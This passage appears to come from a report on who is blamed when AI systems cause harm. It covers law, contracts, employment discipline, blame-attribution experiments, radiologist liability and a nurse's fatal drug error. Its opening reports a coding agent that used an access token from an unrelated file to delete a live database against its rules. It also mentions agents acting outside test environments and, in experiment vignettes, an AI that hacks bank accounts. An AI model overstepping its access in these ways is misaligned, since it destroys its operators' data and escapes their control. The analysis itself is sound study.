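Ferguson's description also doesn't fit every incident. *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (Brinsa, 2026) describes an incident in April 2026 at PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses. A coding agent ran into a problem with its credentials, found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to delete the company's live database in about nine seconds, without anyone having to confirm the deletion. The agent had broken its written safety rules, so nobody could say it was following instructions. But people had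 left a powerful token within its reach, and the cloud platform had not required a second step. Since there is no approver to blame, an inquiry has to examine those choices.

Brinsa, a consultant, stresses that Ferguson's remarks are not law. The commission's written position is narrower. A policy statement that the FTC proposed in July 2026 affirms that the ban on deceptive conduct applies to AI products, according to Reed Smith's *FTC proposes policy prohibiting deceptive steering of AI products and services*. The statement deals with companies that distort their systems' answers for undisclosed ideological purposes, which the FTC says could deceive consumers. That is a different problem from agents that delete databases or refuse loans. The FTC also cannot enforce this ban against banks, which banking regulators supervise instead, so in the loan case the commission could investigate the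 vendor but not the bank.

Ferguson has been reluctant to blame designers for everything their customers do. In 2024 he dissented when the FTC acted against Rytr, whose AI writing tool could produce fake reviews. He argued that the provider of a tool with lawful uses should be liable only if it knew, or had reason to know, that a customer would use it to break the law. The FTC dropped its order against Rytr in December 2025, under his leadership.

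But the commission has since opened an investigation into OpenAI, Anthropic and the safety evaluator METR, partly over agents that acted outside their test environments, Zweifel-Keegan writes in *A view from DC*. Zweifel-Keegan expects companies to need detailed logs of who authorized a task, which permissions they granted and which limits they enforced. If the bank's log recorded only the clerk's click, he would look like the sole decision-maker, but a record of what his screen showed and how many applications were waiting would support his account.

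Criminal law leaves a wider gap because the main federal hacking statute requires intent, which is hard to attribute to anyone when an agent breaks into a system without being told to. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* that it is also unclear whether the model's builder or the business using it is to blame. The law professor Gabriel Weil warned that an agent could do something that would be a crime if a human did it and "no one could be liable under current law".

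Two proposals in Congress would put more responsibility on designers. A bill by Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy would make designers liable if they fail to put reasonable limits on their models' hacking abilities. A draft by Representative Lori Trahan would hold them responsible for harm even if they took reasonable care. The White House's Super Intelligence Force told AI companies in October 2026 to report incidents promptly. Unlike Article 73, that demand has no legal definition of an incident and no fixed deadline.

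### How contracts move the cost

The bank and the vendor can agree how to divide losses between themselves. Software contracts commonly state that the vendor doesn't promise accurate output, and they cap the vendor's liability, often at a year's fees. Suppose the bank pays €100,000 a year, and the agent makes the same mistake with 400 women who each lose €2,360. The bank owes them €944,000 but can recover no more than €100,000 from the vendor. An indemnity, a promise to cover the other side's losses from certain claims, could shift more of the cost to the vendor. A large bank might be able to insist on one for discrimination claims, while a small lender may have to accept the vendor's standard terms.

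Other clauses require human review. OpenAI's terms for individual users, published in December 2024, required them to check output for accuracy, using human review where appropriate. The terms also prohibited using output about a person to make credit decisions. If the bank's contract with its vendor required a trained employee to review every refusal, the vendor could argue that the clerk's quick approval broke the agreement. How the clerk reviewed the application could then decide which company bears the loss, though he has probably never seen the contract.

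This gives the bank a reason to be careful about blaming the employee. To recover money from the vendor, it needs to show that he reviewed the application properly and that the software misled him. If the bank has already dismissed him for carelessness, the vendor can cite the dismissal letter as evidence that his review was careless.

These terms do not bind the applicant, who has no contract with the vendor. Under the Product Liability Directive, a manufacturer cannot use a contract to limit what it owes the victim, even if the victim signed it.

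### When an employer may discipline the clerk

Employment law differs greatly between countries. In nearly every American state, a private employer can dismiss an employee without giving a reason, unless a contract provides otherwise or the real reason is illegal. In Canada, most bank clerks with a year's service can challenge an unjust dismissal. German courts limit what an employee has to pay the employer for a mistake at work. An employee who was only slightly careless pays nothing, while one who was grossly careless may have to pay the full loss.

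The Canadian employment lawyer Vanessa Lapointe would treat AI like any other work tool. In Canadian HR Reporter's *‘It was the AI, not me’* (2026), she says that discipline is appropriate when an employee ignored a policy, did not verify the output or did not use proper judgment. She distinguishes this from a trained employee who followed the policy, double-checked the information and still made a mistake. She says employers should investigate before deciding and not attach automatic penalties to particular kinds of error. They also need approved tools, training and rules on human review in place beforehand, because discipline is harder to justify without them.

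Lapointe's approach works well when employees can follow the policy. Suppose the bank tells its clerks to open every document, which takes ten minutes per application, but still expects 80 decisions a day. A clerk would need more than 13 hours a day to do both. The policy costs the bank almost nothing and gives it grounds to dismiss any clerk whose mistake becomes public. Before disciplining that clerk, the bank should apply the substitution test by finding out whether other clerks open every document.

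The clerk's conduct affects the case for disciplining the clerk much more than it affects the bank's liability to the applicant. The table assumes that a court finds the refusal discriminatory.

| What the clerk did | Bank owes compensation | Case for disciplining him |
|---|---|---|
| Read the employer's letter, which was ambiguous, and misunderstood it | Yes | Very weak |
| Relied on the screen, as his colleagues did under the same quota | Yes | Weak |
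| Had time to read the letter and ignored a clear rule to do so | Yes | Strong |
| Recognized the mistake and approved the refusal anyway | Yes | Very strong |

In most of the United States, the bank could pay the applicant and lawfully dismiss the clerk on the same day, even in the first two situations. The payment depends on how the bank treated the applicant, and the bank can dismiss the clerk without proving that the clerk was at fault. A company can therefore bear all the legal liability while its employee suffers the more serious loss, since $2,360 is trivial for a large bank and the clerk may lose a year's income.

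In an IBM survey of 8,800 employees and 1,500 heads of human resources, 43% of the employees said they take the blame when AI goes wrong. Among the heads of human resources, 41% believed that many employees may not feel safe challenging or overriding AI output. Lapointe cautions that being blamed is not the same as being unfairly disciplined, and the survey can't show how many of these employees had made avoidable mistakes.

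The survey also found that 76% of employees felt safe questioning AI where the head of human resources shared responsibility for choosing which decisions people should make, compared with 43% where human resources had only an advisory role. Companies that share this responsibility with human resources may treat their staff better in other ways, so sharing it may explain only part of the gap.

### Whether oversight duties create someone to blame

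Htin objects that a regulator who requires people to do a task they cannot reliably perform effectively requires them to fail. He gives the example of social workers who use predictive software. People blame them for ignoring the data if they override the software and a tragedy follows, and for enforcing its bias if they follow it and the result is discriminatory. The clerk is in a similar position, since his manager can ask why he ignored the score if he overrides the agent and the borrower stops paying.

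A defender of the AI Act can reply that Articles 14 and 26 place the duties on the vendor and the bank, not on the clerk. If the clerk lacked training or a usable screen, a regulator could treat that as a violation by the companies. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's highest court already held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it. A bank therefore can't count on a clerk's routine approval to avoid the rules on automated decisions.

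Htin would also keep human oversight, but he would make deployers liable for negligence if they gave people a supervisory role without designing the work around human abilities. For loan decisions, he would require systems to show when a case is unfamiliar and which data influenced the result. If the clerk's screen had shown that the refusal depended mainly on employment status, he would have known which document to open. Htin also wants staff to practice with examples of the system failing. If an AI system caused harm that nobody could explain, he would have courts presume that its developer was negligent unless the developer could show that it had followed a recognized safety standard.

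The reply is a persuasive reading of the AI Act, but the bank's duties help the clerk only if somebody investigates the bank, and his manager can discipline him long before a regulator asks about the quota. European lenders have another year before Articles 14 and 26 apply to their credit systems, and the United States has no general federal law equivalent to Article 26. In the meantime, a bank can require its clerks to approve every refusal, and neither law obliges it to give them the time or information to do so properly.

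## Experiments on whom people blame

When a clerk and an AI agent wrongly refuse a loan, the bank's manager may have to decide whom to blame before anyone knows what went wrong. Psychologists study such judgments by giving people short written scenarios, called vignettes, varying a few details, and asking who is responsible. Some have found that people blame a human more for working with an AI, and others have found that people mostly blame the AI. These results conflict less than they seem to, because the researchers gave people different facts and asked them different questions.

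### When nobody knows who made the mistake

*AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments about two-member teams that processed bank loans. In each scenario, an internal investigation found that the team had made an error, but nothing showed which member had made it. Some participants read that the human's teammate was an AI system, and others that it was a colleague. All participants rated the human's responsibility from 0 to 100, where about 50 meant an even split.

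| Participants | Error | Human being judged | Score with an AI teammate | Score with a human teammate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 302 | Discriminatory lending | The participant | 47.8 | 40.8 |
| 602 | Falsified client finances | An employee | 64.6 | 51.4 |
| (same 602) | Wrong file numbers | An employee | 65.0 | 53.8 |
| 296 | Loans too large to repay | The participant | 58.9 | 48.5 |
| 601 | Discriminatory lending | The participant | 55.6 | 45.3 |
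| (same 601) | Discriminatory lending | An employee | 64.1 | 55.1 |

The human scored 7 to 13 points higher with an AI teammate. (The paper also gives 14 for the largest gap, but that doesn't fit its other averages.) The effect was small in the first experiment and moderate in the others, with d (the gap divided by the typical spread of answers) ranging from 0.24 to 0.71. The gap was about the same for falsifying a client's finances as for mixing up file numbers. People also took more responsibility themselves when they imagined having an AI teammate, although the scenario gave them no reason to think the error was theirs.

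Nyilasy and colleagues explain this by perceived autonomy, or how independently each team member seems able to act. People know that an AI works within instructions and limits set by others, so they see the human as the one who could have questioned or overridden it. In the second experiment, participants rated the human's relative autonomy at about 71 with an AI teammate and 53 with a human teammate. A statistical model linked this difference to 5.3 of the 12.2 points of extra responsibility.

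The order of the questions weakens that explanation, because participants rated autonomy after assigning responsibility. Some may have called the human more autonomous to justify their earlier answer. The researchers also tested two other explanations. Participants did not feel that an AI teammate threatened their self-worth. They thought the AI had less of a mind than a colleague, but this did not explain whom they held responsible.

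In the falsified-finances case, answers also varied about twice as much when the teammate was an AI. With two interchangeable employees and no evidence, an even split is the obvious answer, and most people stayed close to it. An AI and a human are not interchangeable, so participants had a reason to favor one side, though probably not all the same side.

All four experiments used imagined errors in a single industry. The researchers did not preregister their hypotheses and planned analyses (record them publicly in advance), which left more room to choose a favorable analysis, although four results in the same direction are unlikely to be luck. The experiments also measured only opinions, and a participant who moves a slider 10 points might not discipline anyone in practice.

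### When the AI chose the harmful method

Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, told participants exactly who had done what. In their first experiment, 50 people read about a user who told an AI system to make money and an AI that did so by hacking bank accounts. Participants rated each party's blame separately on a scale from 0 to 100, giving the AI 78 and the user 45. Later experiments changed who chose the hacking and then swapped the roles of human and AI.

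| Gave the instruction | Chose to hack | Did the hacking | Blame for the human | Blame for the AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | Human | AI | 87 | 47 |
| Human | AI | AI | 50 | 74 |
| AI | AI | Human | 87 | 57 |
| AI | Human | Human | 94 | 26 |

When one party alone chose the crime and carried it out, people blamed that party more. When one party ordered the hacking and the other obeyed, people blamed the human more, whether the human gave the order or followed it. An AI that followed a human's order received a blame score of 47, while a human who followed an AI's order received 87. This fits the idea that people think an AI has less freedom to refuse. People blame an AI heavily when the scenario shows it choosing its own method.

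An approver falls between the first two rows. The booking company's engineer approved a particular deletion, so she was a little like the user who asked for hacking, except that she didn't know the deletion would do harm. The Amazon engineers who apparently let Kiro choose its own repair were more like the user who only asked for money. People would therefore probably blame someone who approved a single action more than someone who gave standing permission. Neither experiment included an approval request, so this is only a prediction.

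Liu and Li (2026), in *AI involvement scenarios and perceived responsibility attribution*, tested a situation closer to approval. Their 300 participants, all aged 18 to 35, read about a legal recommendation that had given too little weight to mitigating information. In one version, the AI only searched and organized documents, and participants rated the human reviewer's responsibility at 5.6 out of 7. In another, the AI drafted a recommendation that the reviewer could revise or reject, and the rating fell to 4.4. It fell to 3.9 when the AI did most of the analysis and the reviewer mainly checked for obvious procedural errors before confirming. Across the three versions, the AI's responsibility rating rose from 2.0 to 4.8.

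Observers were more lenient toward a reviewer whose job was mostly to confirm, but still held that reviewer partly responsible. Liu and Li point out that the AI's abilities, the reviewer's authority and the chances to intervene all changed together, so it is unclear which of them mattered.

### Why the results differ

The loan experiments compared a human who had an AI teammate with a human who had a human teammate, while the hacking experiments compared the human with the AI. The same opinions can support different conclusions, both true, depending on which comparison is made. In the first loan experiment, people rated their own responsibility at 41 with a human colleague and 48 with an AI. They took more responsibility when their teammate was an AI, but if the rest belonged to the AI, its share was still slightly more than half.

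The facts participants knew probably matter most. Participants who knew only that the team had failed had to rely on general beliefs about what humans and AI systems are free to do, whereas those who knew that the AI had decided to rob a bank could blame that specific choice.

The answer scale also affects the results. On a shared scale, each point of blame given to the AI lowers the human's score by one. Separate scales let people blame both, and in the first row of the table above, the two scores add up to 134.

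Even so, adding more parties can reduce the user's blame even when each party is rated on a separate scale. When Carro and Lagnado added a designer who had skipped security tests, participants blamed the user less but rated the AI about the same. When they described the AI as two components, a language model and a tool that carried out its plans, the user's blame fell from 50 to 28, although the user had done the same thing in both versions. A company's incident summary could similarly affect how much readers blame an approver, depending on how many systems and vendors it lists.

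Participants also disagree about whether a machine can deserve blame at all. In *Blaming Humans and Machines* (2023), those who thought it could gave the AI about as much blame as its designer and user, so an average score can hide two groups with opposite views. Results also depend on what "responsible" means. *Human Perceptions on Moral Responsibility of AI* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha, 2021) reports two experiments on bail decisions, with 200 people in each. Participants blamed human and AI agents about equally for the same task, but held humans more responsible in forward-looking senses, which concern what someone ought to do from now on.

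### When an AI leaves the overseer one option

In *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026), 274 people oversaw a simulated delivery drone and then rated their own responsibility, whereas participants in the previous experiments judged a story. Each person watched ten short flights. When the drone got into trouble, six actions appeared, and the person had up to seven seconds to choose one or reject them all. An AI grayed out the actions it classified as unsafe, which left some people with all six options and others with four, two or one. The correct action remained available until the last flight, when the drone crashed whatever the person chose.

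People with one option felt less responsible for a crash than people with two, four or six. Those last three groups did not differ significantly, so having two options was enough to make people feel responsible. People with one option also felt that they had contributed less to the outcome and knew less about the situation.

Faas and colleagues used a test that compares the ranks of people's answers, and reported its statistic, H, instead of a standardized effect size. Dividing H by the number of participants minus one gives a rough effect size.

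- For people's own responsibility, H was 98.87, and 98.87 / 273 is about 0.36. The number of options accounted for roughly 36% of the variation in the rankings.
- For the AI's responsibility, H was 11.35, which gives about 0.04, or 4%.

The researchers write in their abstract that judgments of the AI and its designer did not change. That is correct for the designer, but in their results, people with one option rated the AI slightly differently from people with six.

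Like the one-option screen, an approval button lets a person accept or reject a proposed action. People with one option rejected it only 22 times in about 700 decisions. In the drone's case, however, rejecting everything could not solve the problem. The booking company's engineer could have protected the data by clicking "reject", so she had more control than the drone's overseers.

The one-option group also made the best decisions, because the AI had removed every wrong answer. A company may have good reason to limit choices this way, but it then has less reason to hold the overseer responsible for the result. Faas and colleagues warn that designers might instead offer meaningless alternatives to make people feel responsible.

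### When the AI cannot be legally at fault

Courts do not allow a jury to assign fault to an AI system, so jurors who blame one must put that blame elsewhere. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied where jurors put it. They recruited 199 Americans with college degrees to act as mock jurors in a hypothetical case.

One scenario resembles the booking company's accident. A restaurant owner shared a server with a neighbor who ran an online electronics store. The restaurant owner gave an AI system the password and asked it to fix his slow website, without mentioning the neighbor's data. The server was full, and the AI deleted business data without checking with anyone. The neighbor had ignored two emails recommending free backups.

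Mock jurors first divided the fault among the victim, the user, the company behind the AI and the AI itself. In at least one of their two scenarios, 36% gave the AI some fault. The researchers then told them that an AI cannot legally be at fault and asked them to divide the fault again. In a different scenario, about a leaked manuscript, three participants had first assigned 10% to the victim, 40% to the company, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI. Each of the three reassigned the AI's 15% differently.

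| What the participant did | Victim | Company | User |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave the AI's whole share to the company | 10% | 55% | 35% |
| Raised every share in proportion | 12% | 47% | 41% |
| Shifted fault toward the victim and user | 25% | 30% | 45% |

In the proportional version, each original share is multiplied by 100 / (100 − 15). The company's 40%, for example, becomes about 47%.

If a company should answer for its AI as it would for an employee, the first participant divided the blame correctly. By that standard, some of the AI's share went to the wrong party in 71 of 97 cases, or 73%. If the proportional division is also acceptable, this happened in only 26 of 95 cases, or 27%. Even the lower figure is troubling, because the participants had learned only that they could no longer blame one party, not that anyone had acted differently.

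Nguyen and colleagues connect this to Elish's moral crumple zone. An approver on trial could face the same problem, since a juror who thinks the agent was mostly at fault still has to choose which people or companies to blame. The size of the shift may differ for approvers, because the users in these scenarios had given the AI a task or shared its output rather than approved an action it proposed.

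The researchers then told many of the participants about a rule under which a small change in assigned fault could greatly change who paid. Only 10 of 258 decisions crossed the rule's threshold, compared with 3 of 131 among participants who had not heard of the rule. The researchers propose letting victims collect their full award from any careless user or deployer of the AI. Victims would then lose less when jurors shift fault to a user who has no money, but that user would still carry the larger share.

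### UnitedHealth and its human reviewers

A company can also shift blame between an algorithm and its staff. *Learn from the blame game when AI causes harm* (Killoran and Park, 2026) discusses a 2023 lawsuit over nH Predict, a prediction algorithm (not an AI agent) used by the insurer UnitedHealth. Families of patients who had died allege that it systematically denied care that doctors had approved. They also allege that UnitedHealth knew the tool was wrong 90% of the time and counted on fewer than 1% of patients appealing.

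UnitedHealth denies wrongdoing, and the case is still unresolved. The company says that nH Predict served only as a guide and that human reviewers made every coverage decision. Air Canada had tried to separate itself from its chatbot, whereas UnitedHealth attributes the decisions to people. That defense is fair if the reviewers exercised judgment, but if they mostly confirmed the prediction, it makes them answerable for a process they hardly controlled. Records of how often they departed from the prediction and how long they spent on each case would help to show which is true.

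Killoran and Park argue that institutions should treat public anger at an AI as a clue to what failed, even though the AI can't be responsible. They sort complaints into three kinds. "I don't know how it works" suggests a lack of transparency, "I couldn't change what it decided" suggests that people had too little control, and "it should never allow that to happen" suggests that the system crossed a moral line. Their opinion article does not test whether complaints lead investigators to the right cause. Complaints about control seem most useful when they come from staff, who know whether they could refuse. Complaints from the public are weaker evidence about the cause, since whom people blame can change when they learn a legal rule or see a longer list of parties.

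### The radiologist's bind

Reviewers can be blamed more for a mistake if they made it by overruling an AI. Bernstein and colleagues tested this in an experiment published in NEJM AI in 2025, which Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) summarizes. More than 1,300 laypeople acted as mock jurors and judged radiologists who had missed an abnormality on a scan. In a case where the radiologist missed a brain bleed, 56.3% sided with the patient when no AI was involved, according to AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?*. The share was 72.9% when an AI had correctly flagged the bleed and the radiologist disagreed. When the AI had missed it too, the share was 50%, which was not significantly different from the result without AI.

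Overruling a correct AI therefore hurt the radiologist, while agreeing with a mistaken one gave little protection. Suppose an AI flags 100 scans and only 10 show real bleeding. A radiologist who rejects 91 of the flags, 90 of them correctly, spares 90 healthy patients from further tests. But a jury would hear only about the one wrong rejection. Her safest course is to accept nearly every flag, but then patients bear the anxiety and expense of unnecessary tests and the hospital loses her judgment. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* quotes Grayson Baird, one of the researchers, as saying that for radiologists "the cost of disagreeing with it is too high".

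The jurors had a point, since a radiologist who ignores a correct warning has more information than one who receives no warning. The value of that information depends on how often the warnings are false, and jurors seem to need help taking error rates into account. When the AI had also missed the bleed, the share of participants siding with the patient fell from half to a third if they were told how often the AI's "normal" results were wrong.

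Blame also depends on how the radiologist works. The same team told 282 other mock jurors about a radiologist who dismissed a correct AI flag. Nearly 75% found that she had failed in her duty of care when she had read the scan only once, after seeing the flag, compared with 53% when she had read it both before and after. The first reading showed that she had formed her own opinion, though she was wrong both times. Reading twice takes more time, and AJMC (2026) notes that nobody knows whether it would help when the AI also misses the problem.

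The participants so far were all laypeople, but courts in some countries rely more on medical experts. *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) compared 1,202 American laypeople, 1,358 German laypeople and 248 German physicians. They read about a cancer patient harmed by a chemotherapy dose and rated from 1 to 7 how reasonable the doctor's decision was. The table groups the results by the dose the doctor gave.

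| Dose given | AI's advice | American laypeople | German laypeople | German physicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Recommended it | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Standard | Recommended the other dose | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |
| Nonstandard | Recommended it | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Nonstandard | Recommended the other dose | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |

American laypeople rated a doctor 0.42 points lower for overruling the AI, whichever dose the doctor gave. German physicians gave clearly lower ratings only when the doctor gave a nonstandard dose against the AI's advice, and German laypeople only when the doctor gave a standard dose against its advice. The American results match those of *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021), which used the same scenario. Every average rating was above the midpoint of 4, so even the doctors who overruled the AI seemed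 fairly reasonable to most people.

People who approve an AI agent's actions face the same bind when refusing can also do harm. If an agent proposes shutting down a server because it has detected an intruder, an engineer who refuses and turns out to be wrong is in the radiologist's position. If the agent proposes deleting a database, agreeing is usually more dangerous than refusing.

### What vignettes can say about managers, juries and investigators

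The loan experiments are most relevant to managers in the first hours after an incident, when nobody knows the cause. A manager may lean toward blaming the employee just because the other party was an AI. That is a good reason to check the records before dismissing anyone, which Shinsegae did not do. A manager should also be careful with confessions, because participants accepted extra responsibility for errors they had no reason to think they had made. But none of these experiments put participants under the pressures of a real manager, who knows the employee and may have chosen the AI or may fear for their own job.

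Mock jurors read a short description and answer alone, whereas real jurors can hear days of testimony, see witnesses questioned and argue with one another before they decide. The 73% figure for mock jurors who sided with the patient therefore can't be used to predict how often radiologists would lose in court. The gap between 73% and 56% is more useful because it suggests which facts lawyers on each side will stress. It may also influence settlements, which end most malpractice cases.

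Investigators usually have logs and time, so they are less likely to fill gaps in the evidence with general beliefs about humans and machines. But how they present a case can still influence whom people blame. If they ask people to divide the blame before establishing who chose the harmful action and whether the approver could have stopped it, they recreate the conditions of the loan experiments. Professional training may not be enough to prevent this influence, since the German physicians also judged a doctor partly by whether the AI had agreed.

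None of these researchers measured whether blame changes what people report. Nyilasy and colleagues list willingness to report errors among the behaviors they did not study. An employee who feels responsible for an AI's mistake might report it immediately to limit the damage, or might hide it for fear of punishment. Ratings on a slider can't distinguish between these responses, so the evidence has to come from workplaces where people faced real consequences.

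## The nurse RaDonda Vaught: a fatal drug error, a conviction and its effect on reporting

In December 2017 RaDonda Vaught, a nurse at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Nashville, used the override on a computerized drug cabinet and took out a paralyzing drug instead of a sedative. She injected it into Charlene Murphey, a 75-year-old patient, who died. AI played no part in the death. Vaught admitted the error the same afternoon. Vanderbilt dismissed her, Tennessee revoked her license, and in 2022 a jury convicted her of criminally negligent homicide. Nursing organizations predicted that other nurses would stop reporting their mistakes.

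The cabinet was a much simpler machine than an AI agent. It proposed a drug only after Vaught searched for one, and she then mixed and injected the drug by hand, so she had more chances to catch the error than someone who approves a deletion on a screen. But like many approvers, she accepted the first thing the machine showed her. Her case is most comparable to AI approvals in its aftermath, because a person's fear of punishment for admitting a mistake probably depends very little on which machine was involved.

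### From "VE" to the injection

Murphey had come to the hospital with bleeding in her brain. She was improving, and on December 26 she went to radiology for a full-body scan. She was claustrophobic and asked for something to calm her, so a doctor ordered Versed, a brand of the sedative midazolam. The order entered the system at 2:47 p.m. and a pharmacist verified it two minutes later, according to *Statement of Deficiencies and Plan of Correction* (2018), the inspection report by CMS, the federal agency that runs Medicare.

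Radiology's nurses declined to give the drug because they thought Murphey would need monitoring afterwards. The nurse responsible for her at that moment was covering for a colleague at lunch and couldn't leave the unit, so asked Vaught to give it. Vaught was the unit's "help-all" nurse, a role with no written job description, and she was also training a new colleague. If nobody came, radiology would have to send Murphey back and reschedule the scan.

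| What Vaught did | What could have alerted her | What the hospital or the cabinet contributed |
|---|---|---|
| Searched Murphey's profile for "VE" and found nothing | The order was there, under "midazolam" | The cabinet searched generic names unless the nurse selected brand names |
| Switched to override at 2:59 and chose the first result, vecuronium | A red box saying that overrides were for urgent orders, and a message that the drug was not on Murphey's profile | Two letters were enough to bring up a paralyzing drug, and no pharmacist had to check it |
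| Read the mixing instructions on the back of the vial | The name on the front; vecuronium is a powder and Versed is a liquid | She was doing two jobs at once |
| Mixed the drug and drew it into a syringe | A cap reading "Warning: Paralyzing Agent" | Radiology did not yet have scanners to match a drug's barcode to the patient's order |
| Injected about one milligram and left | Nurses are taught to watch how a patient reacts | Hospital policy did not say how to monitor patients after such drugs |

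Vecuronium paralyzes the muscles used for breathing. Technicians could see Murphey on a camera, but the picture wasn't sharp enough to show whether her chest was moving. A hospital transporter found her unresponsive, and staff called the emergency team at 3:29, half an hour after Vaught took the drug from the cabinet. They restarted her heart, but her brain had gone too long without oxygen, and she died early the next morning.

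Accounts differ on how many warnings Vaught passed. According to the nursing site DailyNurse, prosecutors' documents listed at least five warnings or pop-ups about a paralyzing drug. Hospital staff told federal inspectors about only the two general messages in the table. The difference matters because a nurse who often uses overrides sees general messages all the time and learns to click past them, while missing a message that mentioned paralysis would have been much harder to excuse.

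Overrides seem to have been common. Vaught told the state nursing board that nurses could not get even a bag of fluids without one, according to KFF Health News' *In Nurse’s Trial, Investigator Says Hospital Bears ‘Heavy’ Responsibility for Patient Death*. A former Vanderbilt nurse, testifying for the prosecution, agreed that the cabinets were causing delays in late 2017 and that nurses could use overrides to avoid the delays. But Vanderbilt's medication safety officer, Terry Bosen, testified that the hospital had fixed its technical problems weeks before the error.

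Vaught couldn't find Murphey's sedative because she was searching for a brand name in a list of generic ones. Delays don't explain this particular override, since the drug had been available for ten minutes when she gave up looking for it. *Criminalization of human error and a guilty verdict*, from the patient-safety organization ECRI, lists the inability to search both kinds of name at once among the system failures behind the death. Bosen wrote to the sentencing judge that the cabinet's programmed limits could lead a nurse to pick the wrong drug through confirmation bias, seeing what she expected to see.

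Vaught later gave the nursing board a different account of the search, saying that she would have typed "Versed" in full, according to the Tennessee Court of Appeals' *RaDonda Vaught v. Tennessee Board of Nursing* (2025). But a search for the whole word should not have brought up vecuronium, and she accepted the board's finding that she had typed at least "VE".

### Who reported the error, and to whom

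A colleague discovered Vaught's error before she reported it, which people often leave out when they say she reported herself. Vaught had handed the leftover drug, in a bag she had labeled "Versed", to the nurse who had sent her to radiology. That nurse read the vial within 15 minutes and told her what it was. Vaught went straight to Murphey's room, told the doctors that she had given vecuronium, and filed an incident report that afternoon.

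The colleague told the charge nurse too, so Vaught could not have kept the error secret for long. Staying silent is more realistic when only one person knows. If Vaught had noticed the cap in time and put the vial back, nobody else was likely to discover the near miss. If she had reported it, Vanderbilt could have learned about its search screen without anyone dying.

Vanderbilt's safety team used her report to analyze the error, and stopped nurses from taking vecuronium by override. It left rocuronium, another paralyzing drug, available because doctors sometimes need such a drug within moments. The hospital judged that a delay would be more dangerous than another mix-up.

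Vanderbilt did not report the error to state or federal regulators. Its risk managers told inspectors that the state's reporting rules covered abuse, fires and strikes, among other things, but the hospital's own regulatory officer thought it should have reported the death. A doctor who called the medical examiner's office mentioned a possible medication error but apparently described it as hearsay and did not name the drug. The office accepted the brain bleed as the cause, and the death certificate listed the death as natural. Vanderbilt did tell Murphey's husband about the mistake, according to one of her doctors, and later reached a settlement that barred the family from discussing it publicly.

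The debate about the chilling effect is mostly about nurses, but in this case the nurse reported her error and the hospital withheld the information. Regulators found out about the error months later from an anonymous tip. The makers of drug cabinets have since changed their machines so that nurses have to type more than two letters to see a list of drugs, according to KFF Health News' *Nurse Convicted in Patient’s Death Turns Fatal Drug Error Into a Cautionary Tale*, and many hospitals now scan barcodes wherever patients receive medication. Other hospitals could have started on such changes earlier if Vanderbilt had passed on what its nurse told it.

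### What happened to Vaught and to Vanderbilt

Vanderbilt dismissed Vaught on January 3, 2018, eight days after the error. The same day, it told staff in a safety notice that it was still convening its analysis of the event. Its safety committees completed their work in March, so Vanderbilt, like the owner of Starbucks Korea, punished someone before it had finished finding out what happened.

The Tennessee Department of Health at first chose not to act against Vaught, closing a complaint against her in October 2018 and telling her by letter that its decision was not disciplinary. Federal inspectors arrived at Vanderbilt eight days after that letter. Because of what they found, the government threatened to end the hospital's Medicare agreement on December 9 unless it corrected the problems, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *CMS threatens to terminate Vanderbilt's Medicare contract after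 fatal medication error*. Vanderbilt wrote new rules on monitoring and transporting patients, and barred nurses from starting a shift after December 3 until they had completed training on the rules. The government accepted this plan on November 29, according to Nashville Medical News' *Vanderbilt Comments on Patient Error, CMS Corrective Action Plan* (2018). Vanderbilt stated in the plan that it was not admitting fault.

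The hospital's troubles with regulators then eased while Vaught's grew. In December the health department reopened her case. Prosecutors charged her in early 2019. In 2021 the nursing board found her guilty of unprofessional conduct, neglecting a patient and failing to keep a record, revoked her license and fined her $3,000. Vaught says she left vecuronium out of Murphey's chart because her manager had told her the new computer system would record it.

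On March 25, 2022, the jury acquitted Vaught of reckless homicide but convicted her of criminally negligent homicide and gross neglect of an impaired adult. She faced up to eight years in prison. The judge gave her three years of probation and agreed to expunge the conviction if she completed it, according to KFF Health News' *No Prison Time for Tennessee Nurse Convicted of Fatal Drug Error*. An appeals court upheld the loss of her license in 2025. She now farms sheep and is paid to give talks on hospital safety.

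No agency fined or prosecuted Vanderbilt. At the trial a state investigator, Ramona Smith, read from her notes that the health department believed the hospital bore "a heavy burden of responsibility". One of the department's lawyers said it had not disciplined the hospital because it could do so only for gross negligence. Smith also testified that she had investigated Vaught's error and not the hospital's conduct, although she had found it odd that a death after a drug error was called "natural".

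Vaught's lawyer called her a scapegoat and a "disposable person". "Scapegoat" is only partly right, because she did contribute a great deal to Murphey's death. The defense's stronger complaint is that the authorities looked for fault unevenly. The police investigated one person, and the state used a standard for hospitals that Vanderbilt's failings apparently did not meet. Prosecutors charged only Vaught, just as prosecutors in Arizona had charged only Rafaela Vasquez after the Uber crash. The jury in Nashville could therefore convict or acquit Vaught but could not assign a share of the fault to Vanderbilt.

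### The case for recklessness

Prosecutors did not allege that Vaught meant any harm. KFF Health News' *Nurse Convicted of Neglect and Negligent Homicide for Fatal Drug Error* (2022) reports that one of them, Chad Jackson, compared her to a drunk driver who kills a bystander, and said she was worse because she had been "driving with [her] eyes closed". In AAFS's *The Nurse Rodonda Vought Case*, a hospital investigator similarly argues that patients can expect a nurse to tell a paralyzing drug from a sedative after so many warnings. The investigator adds that the prosecution's critics came almost entirely from nursing organizations, not patient groups.

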